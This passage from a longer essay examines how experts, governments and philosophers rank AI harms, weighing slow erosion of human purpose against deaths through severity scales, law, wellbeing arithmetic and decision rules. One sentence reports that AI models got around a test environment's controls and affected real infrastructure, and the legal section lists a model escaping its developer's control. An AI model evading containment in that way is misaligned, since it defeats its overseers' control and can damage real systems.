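| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
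| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

No column covers meaning, purpose or culture. An expert who thought AI would leave half a country's adults with nothing useful to do would have to rate this under another column, perhaps as a financial loss or a restriction of rights. If those adults kept their incomes and votes, neither column would fit, and the correct rating on this scale might be "negligible".

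The welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks, had no column either, and many experts struggled to rate it. The authors therefore left it out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it was unimportant. A weaker version of that warning applies to the loss of agency and the devaluation of human effort, which at least overlap with rights, democracy and money.

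The rule for combining columns also disadvantages diffuse harms. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk that does substantial damage in all ten areas therefore gets a 3, while one that does severe damage in a single area and none elsewhere gets a 4. Losses that affect a town's jobs, friendships and local politics at once are rated no higher than an equally severe loss in just one of them.

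The scale does include some diffuse harms. If a hundred million people lose 1,000 dollars each, the total of 100 billion dollars reaches the threshold for catastrophe, even though no individual is ruined. The scale treats that loss as equal to a million deaths, or 100,000 dollars per death, which makes it fairly easy for harms measured in money to reach the top. The authors acknowledge that their levels may not match across columns. They suggest, for instance, that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

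The mean severity scores need care as well, because they treat the five levels as equal steps. Suppose one risk is certain to be severe, while another is equally likely to be substantial or catastrophic. Both have a mean of 4. But if the three levels stood for 50, 100,000 and 5 million deaths, the expected harm would be very different:

- Certain to be severe: 1 × 100,000 = 100,000 expected deaths
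- Substantial or catastrophic: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 5,000,000 = about 2.5 million expected deaths

The authors also think that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change. This probably affects the ratings, but the direction isn't obvious. An expert who can't imagine how lost skills would kill a million people may put no points on "catastrophic". Another who has no idea what to expect may spread the points evenly and so put 20 on "catastrophic", nearly as many as dangerous capabilities received on average.

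### Five years, ten years and no date at all

The researchers chose a five-year horizon so that experts could draw on trends they could already see. They thought that looking ten or fifteen years ahead would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results much more useful. A five-year horizon is sensible for cyberattacks, but it leaves out most of the damage from a slow harm. If a harm does the same amount of damage every year for thirty years, a sixth of the total falls within the first five. If the damage rises steadily from one unit in the first year to thirty in the last, the first five years contain 15 units out of 465, or about 3 per cent.

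A short horizon also leaves out delayed damage from earlier choices. If law firms stop training juniors in 2027, they may not run short of experienced lawyers until the 2040s, and a rating that only covers harms up to 2030 would miss the shortage.

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts rated the severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. The entry covers every harm from AI, intended or not, so its rise doesn't show that the experts expect a slow loss of purpose. Some may have been thinking of sudden disasters caused by much more capable systems in the 2030s.

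The British government avoids the problem by separating slow harms from sudden ones. Its National Risk Register places acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, on a chart of likelihood and impact. In 2025 it also published a *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 long-running problems that gradually weaken the economy, communities or national security. The analysis describes these problems and explains how they affect each other, but doesn't place them on the register's chart.

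This gives slow harms attention that they would probably lose in a direct comparison with a pandemic. But the two documents don't provide a single ranking of both kinds of harm, so a ministry with one budget would know more about each kind and still have to decide how to divide its money between them.

### Urgency and consequences

Another approach is to rank harms on two dimensions and keep them apart. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, judges AI harms by urgency and by potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene. Consequences depend on how many people a harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The report sets no numerical thresholds for either, and matches each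 combination with a response:

| | Limited consequences | Wide or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **High urgency** | Respond quickly and contain the harm, as with fraud | Test before release, and be ready to shut the system down |
| **Low urgency** | Manage routinely and review now and then | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Harms that build up gradually are in the bottom right. This is a better place than 20th out of 24 because it takes duration and reversibility into account. The report recommends tracking these harms across age groups and occupations, and changing training, teaching and support for people who lose their jobs as the findings come in. But monitoring is easy to promise and easy to postpone. This approach also depends on having time to act once the data are clear, and the people who collect the data can't be sure of that.

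The report also divides AI risks into five areas and compares the evidence for each. It describes present harm as limited in the area closest to the erosion of purpose, which covers employment, education and independent judgement. In one of its examples, from the Bank of Korea, the number of Koreans aged 15 to 29 in work fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those losses in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

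Slow harms seem to have less evidence behind them partly because of how people collect it. The World Internet Conference draws on an AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which counted about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. The monitor's cases come from news reports, which works for fraud and cyberattacks but misses harms that involve no distinct incident, such as the retired teacher's loss of her role.

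The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, gives more space to the slow harms. It covers risks to human autonomy as a separate topic, alongside effects on employment, and doesn't rank them against other risks. Its evidence includes a study of doctors who had used AI for several months to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found growths in about 22 per cent of examinations, compared with 28 per cent before they started using AI. The study goes further than short online experiments because it found a loss of skill in people doing real work, but it doesn't show that the doctors found their work less meaningful.

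### Harms that no list contains

The 24 risks in the Delphi study came from a review whose categories were meant to cover the whole range of AI risks. But those categories came from risks that somebody had already documented, so an unforeseen side effect gets no points, just like a risk that every expert considered harmless.

Experts cannot rank a harm that nobody has thought of, as happened with the refrigerants known as CFCs. Engineers adopted them around 1930 because earlier refrigerants could poison people or catch fire, and CFCs did neither. A panel of experts asked at the time to rank the dangers of refrigerators would have put CFCs near the bottom. Two chemists first proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, so more experts or more rounds of voting in 1930 would not have helped.

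Broad categories can still cover some events that nobody foresaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls of a test environment and affected real infrastructure, an incident that the World Internet Conference cites. The Delphi experts had finished voting eight months earlier, so they could not have described that incident, but their list included AI with dangerous capabilities and AI that acts against its designers' goals. Either entry could cover it. Some of the points the experts gave to such entries may therefore reflect a general fear of surprises, but nobody can tell how many because the experts didn't rate that fear separately.

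Broad categories work less well for harms that nobody connects with AI risk. If hospital software takes up the spare moments when nurses used to talk, a reader could classify the resulting mistakes as overreliance or lack of robustness, but neither category would have led the hospital to expect them. The authors warn that not every catastrophe will fit the predefined categories.

A reserve for unexpected trouble depends on noticing that trouble quickly, and few governments are well prepared to do so. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

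### What the law counts

Legal definitions also rank harms by determining which ones a company must look for. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish how they assess and manage *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

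An unforeseen side effect falls outside this definition because the definition covers only foreseeable risks. The erosion of purpose is foreseeable but involves no single incident, and usually no death or damaged property. Even a deadly harm can fall outside the definition if the deaths are spread out enough. A model that contributed to one death a week for two years would be involved in more than 100 deaths without reaching 50 in any one incident.

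Legislators have good reasons for such limits. A company can test whether its model helps people make a virus, and a court can decide whether the company tested carelessly. It would be much harder to hold one developer responsible for the decline of a country's choirs, because thousands of firms, schools and households would have contributed. Leaving a harm out of SB 53 doesn't mean it is small, and other laws, such as those on employment or education, may be better suited to it. But readers may wrongly assume that the harms developers can be held responsible for are the ones that matter most.

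The European Union's approach can cover a wider range of harms. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it and build the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company could therefore add the erosion of purpose to its list.

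It is less clear whether a company would have to act. The code's description of systemic risks gives weight to harms that develop faster than people can respond, which makes a slow harm less likely to qualify. But it also gives weight to harms that are hard to reverse or that set off further harms, which favours including it. A company that would rather not study a slow harm could probably find grounds for leaving it out.

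The code also partly makes up for the AI Act's restriction to actual or reasonably foreseeable effects by calling for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour rather than a known danger. Such tests can reveal strange behaviour in a model, but they are unlikely to reveal that nurses will stop talking to each other, because that depends on how a particular hospital works.

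### Why the public may rank them differently

Experts and the public often disagree about which risks are greatest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes how several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while a group of professional risk assessors put it 20th. The assessors put X-rays seventh, and the League's members put them 22nd.

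The assessors' ranking closely matched the number of deaths each year. The other groups could estimate deaths reasonably well when asked, but their idea of risk included more than deaths. Slovic found that two clusters of qualities explained much of how they judged risk. *Dread* is high for harms that seem uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and unfairly distributed. *Unfamiliarity*, which he calls unknown risk, is high for harms that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

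The erosion of purpose will probably arouse little dread, because nobody dies of it directly and people choose to use the software. It is unfamiliar, since its effects are delayed and hard to observe, but in Slovic's work unfamiliarity influenced demands for regulation less than dread did. An unforeseen side effect can't arouse dread until someone has described it, but its rank may then rise very quickly. Slovic argues that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people more than a large one in a familiar system, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but greatly damaged the nuclear industry.

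Survey evidence on AI only partly fits this account. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people who saw AI as a high risk to society to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27 per cent, was that AI weakens human skills and connections. The public therefore seems to give the erosion of purpose more weight than dread alone would predict. However, an open-ended question doesn't measure severity, and people may have mentioned what they had noticed in their own families.

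Some of the disagreement between experts and the public about slow harms may come from the rating scales experts are given. Slovic's assessors judged risk mainly by deaths, and the Delphi experts had to use a scale of deaths, dollars and damaged institutions. When the Delphi experts could choose their top concerns without that scale, they moved overreliance from 20th place to eighth, closer to what Pew's respondents said.

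## How much does a loss of purpose count against deaths?

The severity scale in the MIT study has no column for purpose, so a ministry that wants to compare lost purpose with deaths must decide for itself how much lost purpose is as bad as one death. The answer depends on what people lose when they lose purpose, which philosophers disagree about. Their accounts are easiest to tell apart in an imaginary society where everyone is healthy and well off, and AI does everything better than people can.

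The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a society in *Deep Utopia* (2024) and calls it "post-instrumental" because human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom regards the end of paid work as a fairly shallow problem, since people could fill their days with hobbies, sport and conversation. Purpose would be harder to find if even self-improvement became pointless, for instance because tiny robots could exercise your muscles while you slept.

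### Three accounts of meaning

On a *subjective* account, a life has meaning if the person living it finds it fulfilling. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, separates fulfilment from ordinary pleasure. A hot fudge sundae is pleasant but rarely fulfilling, while writing a book can be both fulfilling and stressful. On this account, people in the comfortable society lose meaning only if they feel less fulfilled. They lose none if they find their gardens and card games as fulfilling as they once found their jobs. If they are bored instead, a drug that made card games fulfilling would fully restore the meaning they lost.

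Wolf tests this idea with the philosopher Richard Taylor's version of the Sisyphus myth. The gods have condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. Out of pity, they give him a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thinks his life is now very good, but Wolf thinks it still lacks something, because nothing comes of his efforts. She thinks he might even be worse off than before, because he must either imagine a value in the task that isn't there or have become too dull to notice that it's missing.

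On an *objective* account, meaning requires real achievement, so a person's efforts must do some good. Hammerton reports that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz has a theory of this kind. By its standard, the comfortable society loses a great deal of meaning. For example, a chemist who spends ten years finding a new drug adds nothing to anyone's health if AI could have found it in a few hours.

Danaher and Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* that automation reduces the chance of real achievement at work. Scripter (2024) replies in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that their thesis is ambiguous, because achievements could really disappear or only seem to. The difference affects how a ministry could help. Showing a nurse how her patients benefit from her work could help if she wrongly feels useless, but not if they no longer benefit.

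Wolf combines the two accounts. In her view, meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so a person must love something worth loving and actively engage with it. Suppose Sisyphus's stone scared away vultures that would have attacked a nearby village. Wolf thinks this would hardly make his life more meaningful if he didn't care about the village. Similarly, an assembly-line worker who takes no pride in a valuable job may reasonably feel that something is missing.

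On Wolf's account, an activity can be meaningful even if nobody needs its results, so the comfortable society loses less meaning than it does on Metz's. A cellist can love music and play it, and music remains worth loving even if AI plays it better. Wolf's examples of active engagement include creating, protecting and honouring something valuable. People in the comfortable society would have less reason to create or protect valuable things, but they could still honour them.

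A life spent admiring AI's symphonies would probably not be meaningful by Wolf's test, because she says that passively recognising something's value is not enough. According to Hammerton, though, Bostrom suggests that virtuously loving and appreciating good things could make a life meaningful even if it produced nothing.

### Games, relationships and self-chosen aims

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the automation of work because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. He is much less positive about automation in the rest of life, which could block achievement, distract people and make them passive. His related chapter, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), describes a paradox in which the technology that frees people from bad jobs would probably also take over science and charity, where many of them might have hoped to find meaning.

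Danaher considers merging people with machines so that people could keep up, but he doubts this would work in time. He prefers to leave practical problems to the machines and let people spend their lives on friends, family and games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary triumph over unnecessary obstacles. For example, a golfer could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use a club.

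Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose. Players can still gain real skills and friendships. He argues that a life of games would suit a craftsperson, who cares about doing something well for its own sake, because no employer or market would interfere.

This is a good answer on the subjective account, but on the objective account most of the loss remains, since winning a game doesn't improve the world. Yorke (2018) also objects that Suits's own utopia of games requires a culture we cannot currently imagine. If he is right, we are poor judges of whether its people would be satisfied.

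Bostrom suggests some less trivial aims in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview. People often want a particular person to do something, and a machine can't do it in that person's place. Many traditions also need people to take part, so a village that sent robots to dance round its maypole would not really have kept the custom going. Bostrom thinks people would notice more of these "quiet values" once they had no urgent problems.

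Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* finds some of Nick Bostrom's ideas gimmicky, such as giving a friend a purpose by arranging to be sad unless the friend climbs Everest. The review also doubts that sport would stay exciting if a computer could predict every weightlifter's results from their genes and training. That doubt seems too pessimistic about amateurs, who still play chess long after computers mastered it.

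Both philosophers describe societies that have had time to adjust, and Danaher's hopes depend on everyone having enough to live on. A translator who loses her work next spring could be unhappy for years, even if games and traditions eventually satisfy her grandchildren.

Hammerton also objects that Bostrom suggests great pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. A ministry weighing lost purpose against deaths needs some way to make such comparisons.

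### Counting points and years

Some economists make such comparisons using the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or *point-year* for short (What Works Wellbeing, 2020). One point-year is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. People rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, and each point counts equally, whoever gains or loses it.

Suppose that AI erodes the purpose of a billion people, and each loses half a point for 20 years. A separate AI disaster kills a million people, who would each have lived another 40 years at 7 points. The totals are:

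- Lost purpose: 1 billion × 0.5 × 20 = 10 billion point-years
- Deaths: 1 million × 7 × 40 = 280 million point-years

The total for the loss of purpose is almost 36 times the total for the deaths. These figures are invented, and much of the gap comes from assuming that the loss lasts 20 years. If people lose half a point for only one year before adapting, the total for the loss falls to 500 million. That is still more than the total for the deaths, but the deaths would rank higher if the loss lasted less than about seven months.

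Losing a job may lower people's life satisfaction for a long time. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used 15 years of German survey data and found that, on average, people partly recovered after becoming unemployed but did not return to their old level of satisfaction, even after finding new work. Someone who loses a smaller role, such as writing letters for neighbours, may recover faster.

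The total for deaths also depends on the *zero point*, the level of satisfaction at which a life is no better for the person than no life at all. The calculation above puts it at 0. If it is 2 instead, each lost year counts as 5 points, and the total for deaths falls to 200 million point-years. The total for lost purpose stays the same, because the people affected are alive either way and only the change in their satisfaction counts.

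Moving the zero point from 0 to 2 doesn't change the ranking when the loss of purpose lasts 20 years, but it can when the two harms are close in size. A six-month loss comes to 250 million point-years, which is less than the total for the deaths if the zero point is 0, but more if it is 2. Survey researchers usually ask people only how satisfied they are, so the answers don't show which zero point is right.

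Satisfaction surveys may also fail to measure purpose. If the gods made Sisyphus want to roll his stone forever, he would rate his life a 10, even though the task would still achieve nothing. People may judge their lives by comparison with their neighbours, so if everyone in a town lost their roles at once, the town's average score might hardly change.

In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations*, Oishi and Diener (2014) compared 132 countries and found that people in the richer ones were more satisfied with their lives but less likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion explained part of the difference. People in a country could therefore become more satisfied with their lives while losing some of their sense of purpose.

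A ministry could measure purpose separately, as Britain's statistics office does by asking people how worthwhile they find the things they do. It would then have to decide how much one point of purpose is worth in points of satisfaction. If meaning is objective, these surveys would still miss part of the harm, because people can be wrong about whether they achieve anything.

Some governments use point-years despite these problems. A background paper for the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* recommends a central value of £13,000 per point-year. At that rate, preventing one person from losing half a point for a year is worth £6,500, which a ministry could compare with the cost of subsidising an apprenticeship.

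The paper's conversion is linear, so a fall from 8 to 7.5 counts as much as a fall from 3 to 2.5. A billion people losing half a point each also counts the same as a hundred million losing 5 points each, although a loss of 5 points could leave someone in despair.

### Can many small losses outweigh a death?

If small losses simply add up, enough of them will outweigh any number of deaths. Suppose a headache is a loss of one point for one day. A death that means a loss of 280 point-years would then be as bad as about 102,000 headaches, and a ministry should let one person die to prevent 103,000 headaches. Many people find this absurd. Mann's *The relevance view* discusses a standard example, Life for Headaches, in which one person needs life-saving treatment and millions want relief from a headache.

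The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of adding up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, equipment at a television station has fallen on a man named Jones and is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him requires interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

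If the ministry compares people one by one in this way, it ranks the deaths first, because each person who dies loses 280 point-years, compared with 10 for each person who loses some purpose. The second group is a thousand times larger, but that doesn't affect the ranking.

Defenders of adding up harms across people can answer that governments often accept some deaths for small benefits. A lower speed limit would save lives and cost millions of drivers a few minutes each, but few people think every country must adopt the lowest possible limit. A critic can reply that each driver bears some of the risk and gets some of the convenience, so she might accept the trade-off for herself. That justification would apply to AI only if the people at risk of dying were also the ones who stood to keep their purpose.

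Comparing people strictly one by one also has consequences that are hard to accept. It would mean saving one person from death rather than any number of people from spending the rest of their lives in bed. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to avoid both extremes with a *relevance view*, on which small claims count only if they are serious enough beside the largest one. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out in steps:

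1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more help would improve the person's life, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

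Voorhoeve's *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017) offers a test for the fourth step. A claim counts if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with a man who will never leave his bed without help and wants to be helped before a dying stranger. It is much harder to sympathise with someone who would let a stranger die to keep her own satisfaction at 7 instead of 6.5.

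On this test, the deaths in the example probably come first, but some people could lose far more than the average of half a point. Suppose a hundred million people lost 5 points for 20 years and the other 900 million lost nothing. Each of the hundred million would lose 100 point-years, more than a third of what a person loses by dying. Claims that large would probably be relevant, and together they would outweigh the deaths. The ministry therefore can't apply the relevance view until it knows how the loss is spread.

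### Going round in a circle

The relevance view can also fail to produce a ranking. To see this, suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and measure strength by point-years alone:

| Harm | People affected | Loss for each person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 million | 280 | 280 million |
| Severe loss of purpose (3 points for 20 years) | 10 million | 60 | 600 million |
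| Slight loss of purpose (half a point for 20 years) | 1 billion | 10 | 10 billion |

The severe loss ranks above the deaths because its total is higher and a loss of 60 is large enough to be relevant beside one of 280. The slight loss ranks above the severe one for the same reasons. But the deaths rank above the slight loss, because a loss of 10 is less than a tenth of 280 and so too small to be relevant. Each harm therefore ranks above one of the others and below the third.

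The rule can still be used when the ministry has to choose which of the three harms to prevent. The slight losses don't count beside the deaths, and the severe losses outweigh the deaths, so under the rule the ministry should prevent the severe losses. But if another country then offered to prevent the deaths, the ministry would have to switch to preventing the slight losses, even though neither kind of loss had changed.

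Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's theory requires circular choices and that his attempt to solve the resulting problems fails. Mann defends the theory against Tomlin's related objection that it breaks plausible rules of consistency. A ministry could still use the theory to choose between two programmes, but it shouldn't expect to rank a long list of harms consistently.

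### Harms too small to notice

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues against a view that goes further than Scanlon's, that a loss too small for anyone to notice doesn't count at all. In its famous case of the harmless torturers, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns up the current on his victim's machine a thousand times, so slightly that the victim can't feel any single change but ends up in agony.

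The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button once, which turns up the current very slightly on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks the torturers still act wrongly, because together they cause terrible pain.

The retired teacher could lose her role in much the same way. If forty neighbours each used to bring her one letter a year, she would hardly notice if one of them stopped, but she would notice if they all did. Her neighbours are not torturers, but a company that sells them an AI assistant can't show that the assistant is harmless by pointing out how little each use changes.

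Each victim in Parfit's case ends up in agony, so the case supports adding together many small causes of one person's suffering. It doesn't settle whether a billion slight losses can outweigh a million deaths, because that depends on adding together the small losses of many people. Scanlon could agree with Parfit about the torturers, since every victim has a serious complaint.

For the erosion of purpose, it therefore matters how much each person loses in total. A loss of half a point may be too small to count beside a death. But if people lose another half point every year for six years, they reach the severe loss in the table, which was large enough to be relevant.

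### When neither harm is worse

There may be no exact number of people losing their purpose that would be as bad as one death. Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both. We can still compare some incommensurable values, as when we judge that losing a leg is worse than missing a bus. Some philosophers hold that certain things are also incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them is true.

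Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.

To see how this differs from equality, suppose that one programme would prevent a million deaths, another would protect the purpose of a billion people, and the minister judges after long thought that neither is better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. A programme that would prevent a million and one deaths is clearly better than the first, but the minister may still be unable to say that it is better than protecting the purpose of a billion people. If she is right not to call it better, the original two programmes were not equal.

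The minister might not know which is better. Chang argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that ignorance doesn't explain such cases, and reaches parity by ruling out the alternatives. Others, such as John Broome, think the word "better" is vague here, much as "bald" is vague for a man with a little hair. If either view is right, she couldn't settle the matter by collecting more data.

This makes a numbered ranking impossible. The improved life-saving programme must go above the original one, but the purpose programme can't go above or below either of them. Giving it the same rank as the original would wrongly put it below the improved version. The ministry can produce only a partial ranking, with the two life-saving programmes in order and the purpose programme unranked against both.

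A partial ranking still excludes some choices. The ministry should not pay for the original life-saving programme if the improved one costs the same. Parity also has limits, since protecting ten people from a loss of purpose would clearly matter less than preventing a million deaths.

In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang uses parity to resist arguments that trade quality for quantity in small steps. For example, someone could start with a million deaths and claim that a slightly milder harm to many more people would be worse. By repeating this step, they could conclude that billions of people each losing half a point is worse than the million deaths.

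Chang accepts that a large increase in quantity can make up for a small drop in quality. But if some harms in the chain are only on a par with the one before, the chain doesn't prove that the last harm is worse than the first. The ministry could then reasonably protect either lives or purpose, but it would have to defend its choice without claiming that the other harm was smaller.

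## How can one choose without probabilities?

Suppose the ministry puts aside its doubts about comparing lost purpose with deaths and agrees on a scale of welfare from 0 to 100. It still has no agreed probabilities, so it can't work out which programme has the lowest expected harm. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that need no probabilities, but the rules can give different answers even for a very small table, such as this one with invented figures:

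| Option | Neither harm | Severe side effect | Severe erosion of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: guard against side effects | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| B: protect purpose | 70 | 40 | 45 |
| C: split the money | 80 | 50 | 35 |

A does best if neither harm occurs, because the ministry can spend an unused reserve on other emergencies but can't recover apprenticeship subsidies it has already paid. After an erosion of purpose, C does slightly better than the average of A and B, because the first euros spent on protecting roles save the easiest roles to save. The table leaves out the state in which both harms occur. It also leaves out any state nobody has thought of, which is a separate problem.

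The ministry can begin by discarding *dominated* options. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A programme worth 75, 45 and 30 would be discarded, because C beats it in every column. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three remain. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that decision theorists agree on discarding dominated options, and that the hard part is choosing among those that remain.

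### Four rules

In the formulas below, w(a, s) is the welfare that option a gives in state s.

- *Equal weights* treats all states as equally probable. It selects the option with the highest average, which is the sum of w(a, s) over all states divided by the number of states.
- *Maximin* selects the option whose worst outcome is best, which is the one with the highest value of min w(a, s) over all states.
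- *Minimax regret* starts from the regret of each option in each state, max w(d, s) − w(a, s), where d ranges over all the available options. It selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- *Hurwicz's rule* combines the best and worst outcomes, using a weight h between 0 and 1. It selects the option with the highest value of h × max w(a, s) + (1 − h) × min w(a, s), with both taken over all states.

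The equal-weights rule goes back to the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, who died in 1705. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which discusses maximin and minimax regret in connection with AI, traces maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951 as an improvement on maximin. According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz published his rule the same year in notes for the Cowles Commission, a research institute.

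The first three rules each select a different option:

| Option | Average | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **56.7** | 20 | 25 |
| B | 51.7 | **40** | 20 |
| C | 55.0 | 35 | **10** |

Regret is how many points a choice falls short of the best one the ministry could have made had it known the state. If an erosion of purpose occurs, B is the best choice, with 45 points. A gives 20, so its regret in that state is 25. C is not the best choice in any state, but its regret is never more than 10.

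Under Hurwicz's rule, A scores 20 + 70h, B scores 40 + 30h and C scores 35 + 45h. B is best when h is below 1/3, C when h is between 1/3 and 0.6, and A when h is above 0.6. At h = 0, the rule is the same as maximin.

Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) describes a way to find a person's h. The minister compares an option worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other with an option worth x in both. If she finds them equally good when x is 3/8, her h is 3/8. With that weight, C scores 51.9, B 51.3 and A 46.3. C's lead is so small that a slightly more pessimistic minister would choose B.

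Hurwicz's rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. A would score the same if its welfare after a severe side effect were 21 instead of 60, even though A is meant to guard against side effects. Luce and Raiffa give a more extreme case with a hundred states. The rule scores an option worth 0 in one state and 1 in the other 99 the same as an option worth 1 in that one state and 0 in the rest.

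Critics find this absurd. Hurwicz's defenders reply that the critics are assuming the truth is more likely to be one of the 99 states than the single one, which someone completely ignorant can't know. That reply is fair when ignorance is complete, but the ministry is rarely that ignorant.

### Is maximin too cautious?

The usual objection to maximin is that it disregards gains. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, one option gives 0 in one state and 100 in another, while a second option gives 1 in both. Maximin selects the second option, and would still select it if the 1 were 0.00001 and the 100 were a million. In the ministry's table, maximin would still favour B even if A were worth 9,000 when neither harm occurs.

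Maximin's caution makes sense against an opponent who gains whatever you lose, since the opponent will try to bring about your worst outcome. AI's effects on society are not such an opponent. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) rejected the claim that the minimax rule assumes a malevolent nature. He thought that people who called the rule "ultrapessimistic" were confusing loss with negative income. By loss he meant the shortfall from the best available choice, so his answer defends minimax regret but gives little support to a ministry that applies maximin to levels of welfare.

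Wald's defenders can point out that the two rules sometimes coincide. One example in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) is the choice between accepting and rejecting a batch of goods, some of which may be defective. The right decision has a loss of zero however many defects there are. Apart from the cost of inspection, the largest loss is then also the largest regret, so the objection that Wald's rule is too pessimistic doesn't apply. But in the ministry's table, every option brings a loss in the erosion state, where even B gives only 45.

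Maximin can also make evidence useless. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) compares an existing policy, whose effects on welfare are known, with a proposed one. A vote shows how many people would gain from the change, but not the size of anyone's gain or loss. Because the losers might lose everything and the winners might gain almost nothing, maximin keeps the existing policy whatever the vote. Minimax regret selects the new policy if the share of people who prefer it is larger than average welfare under the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If average welfare is 0.6, for example, 70 per cent support is enough.

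Another test adds the same amount to every option in one state. Suppose a foreign government promises a grant worth 35 points if a severe erosion of purpose occurs, whatever the ministry has done. In that state A now gives 55, B gives 80 and C gives 70. Maximin now selects A instead of B, because A's worst outcome has risen to 55. Minimax regret still selects C, because the differences between the options have not changed.

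Some people think the grant should change nothing, since the ministry's choice makes the same difference with or without it. But a family with savings might understandably take a risk it would otherwise avoid, and a maximin ministry can defend its response to the grant in the same way. Luce and Raiffa call maximin extremely conservative, but allow that this may suit some situations. The case for maximin is strongest when a bad enough outcome is ruinous and further gains matter little. If a society below 40 points could never recover, B would be a sensible choice. If 35 points is only a little worse than 40, B gives up 10 points in each of the other two states for very little security.

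### Regret and the options on the table

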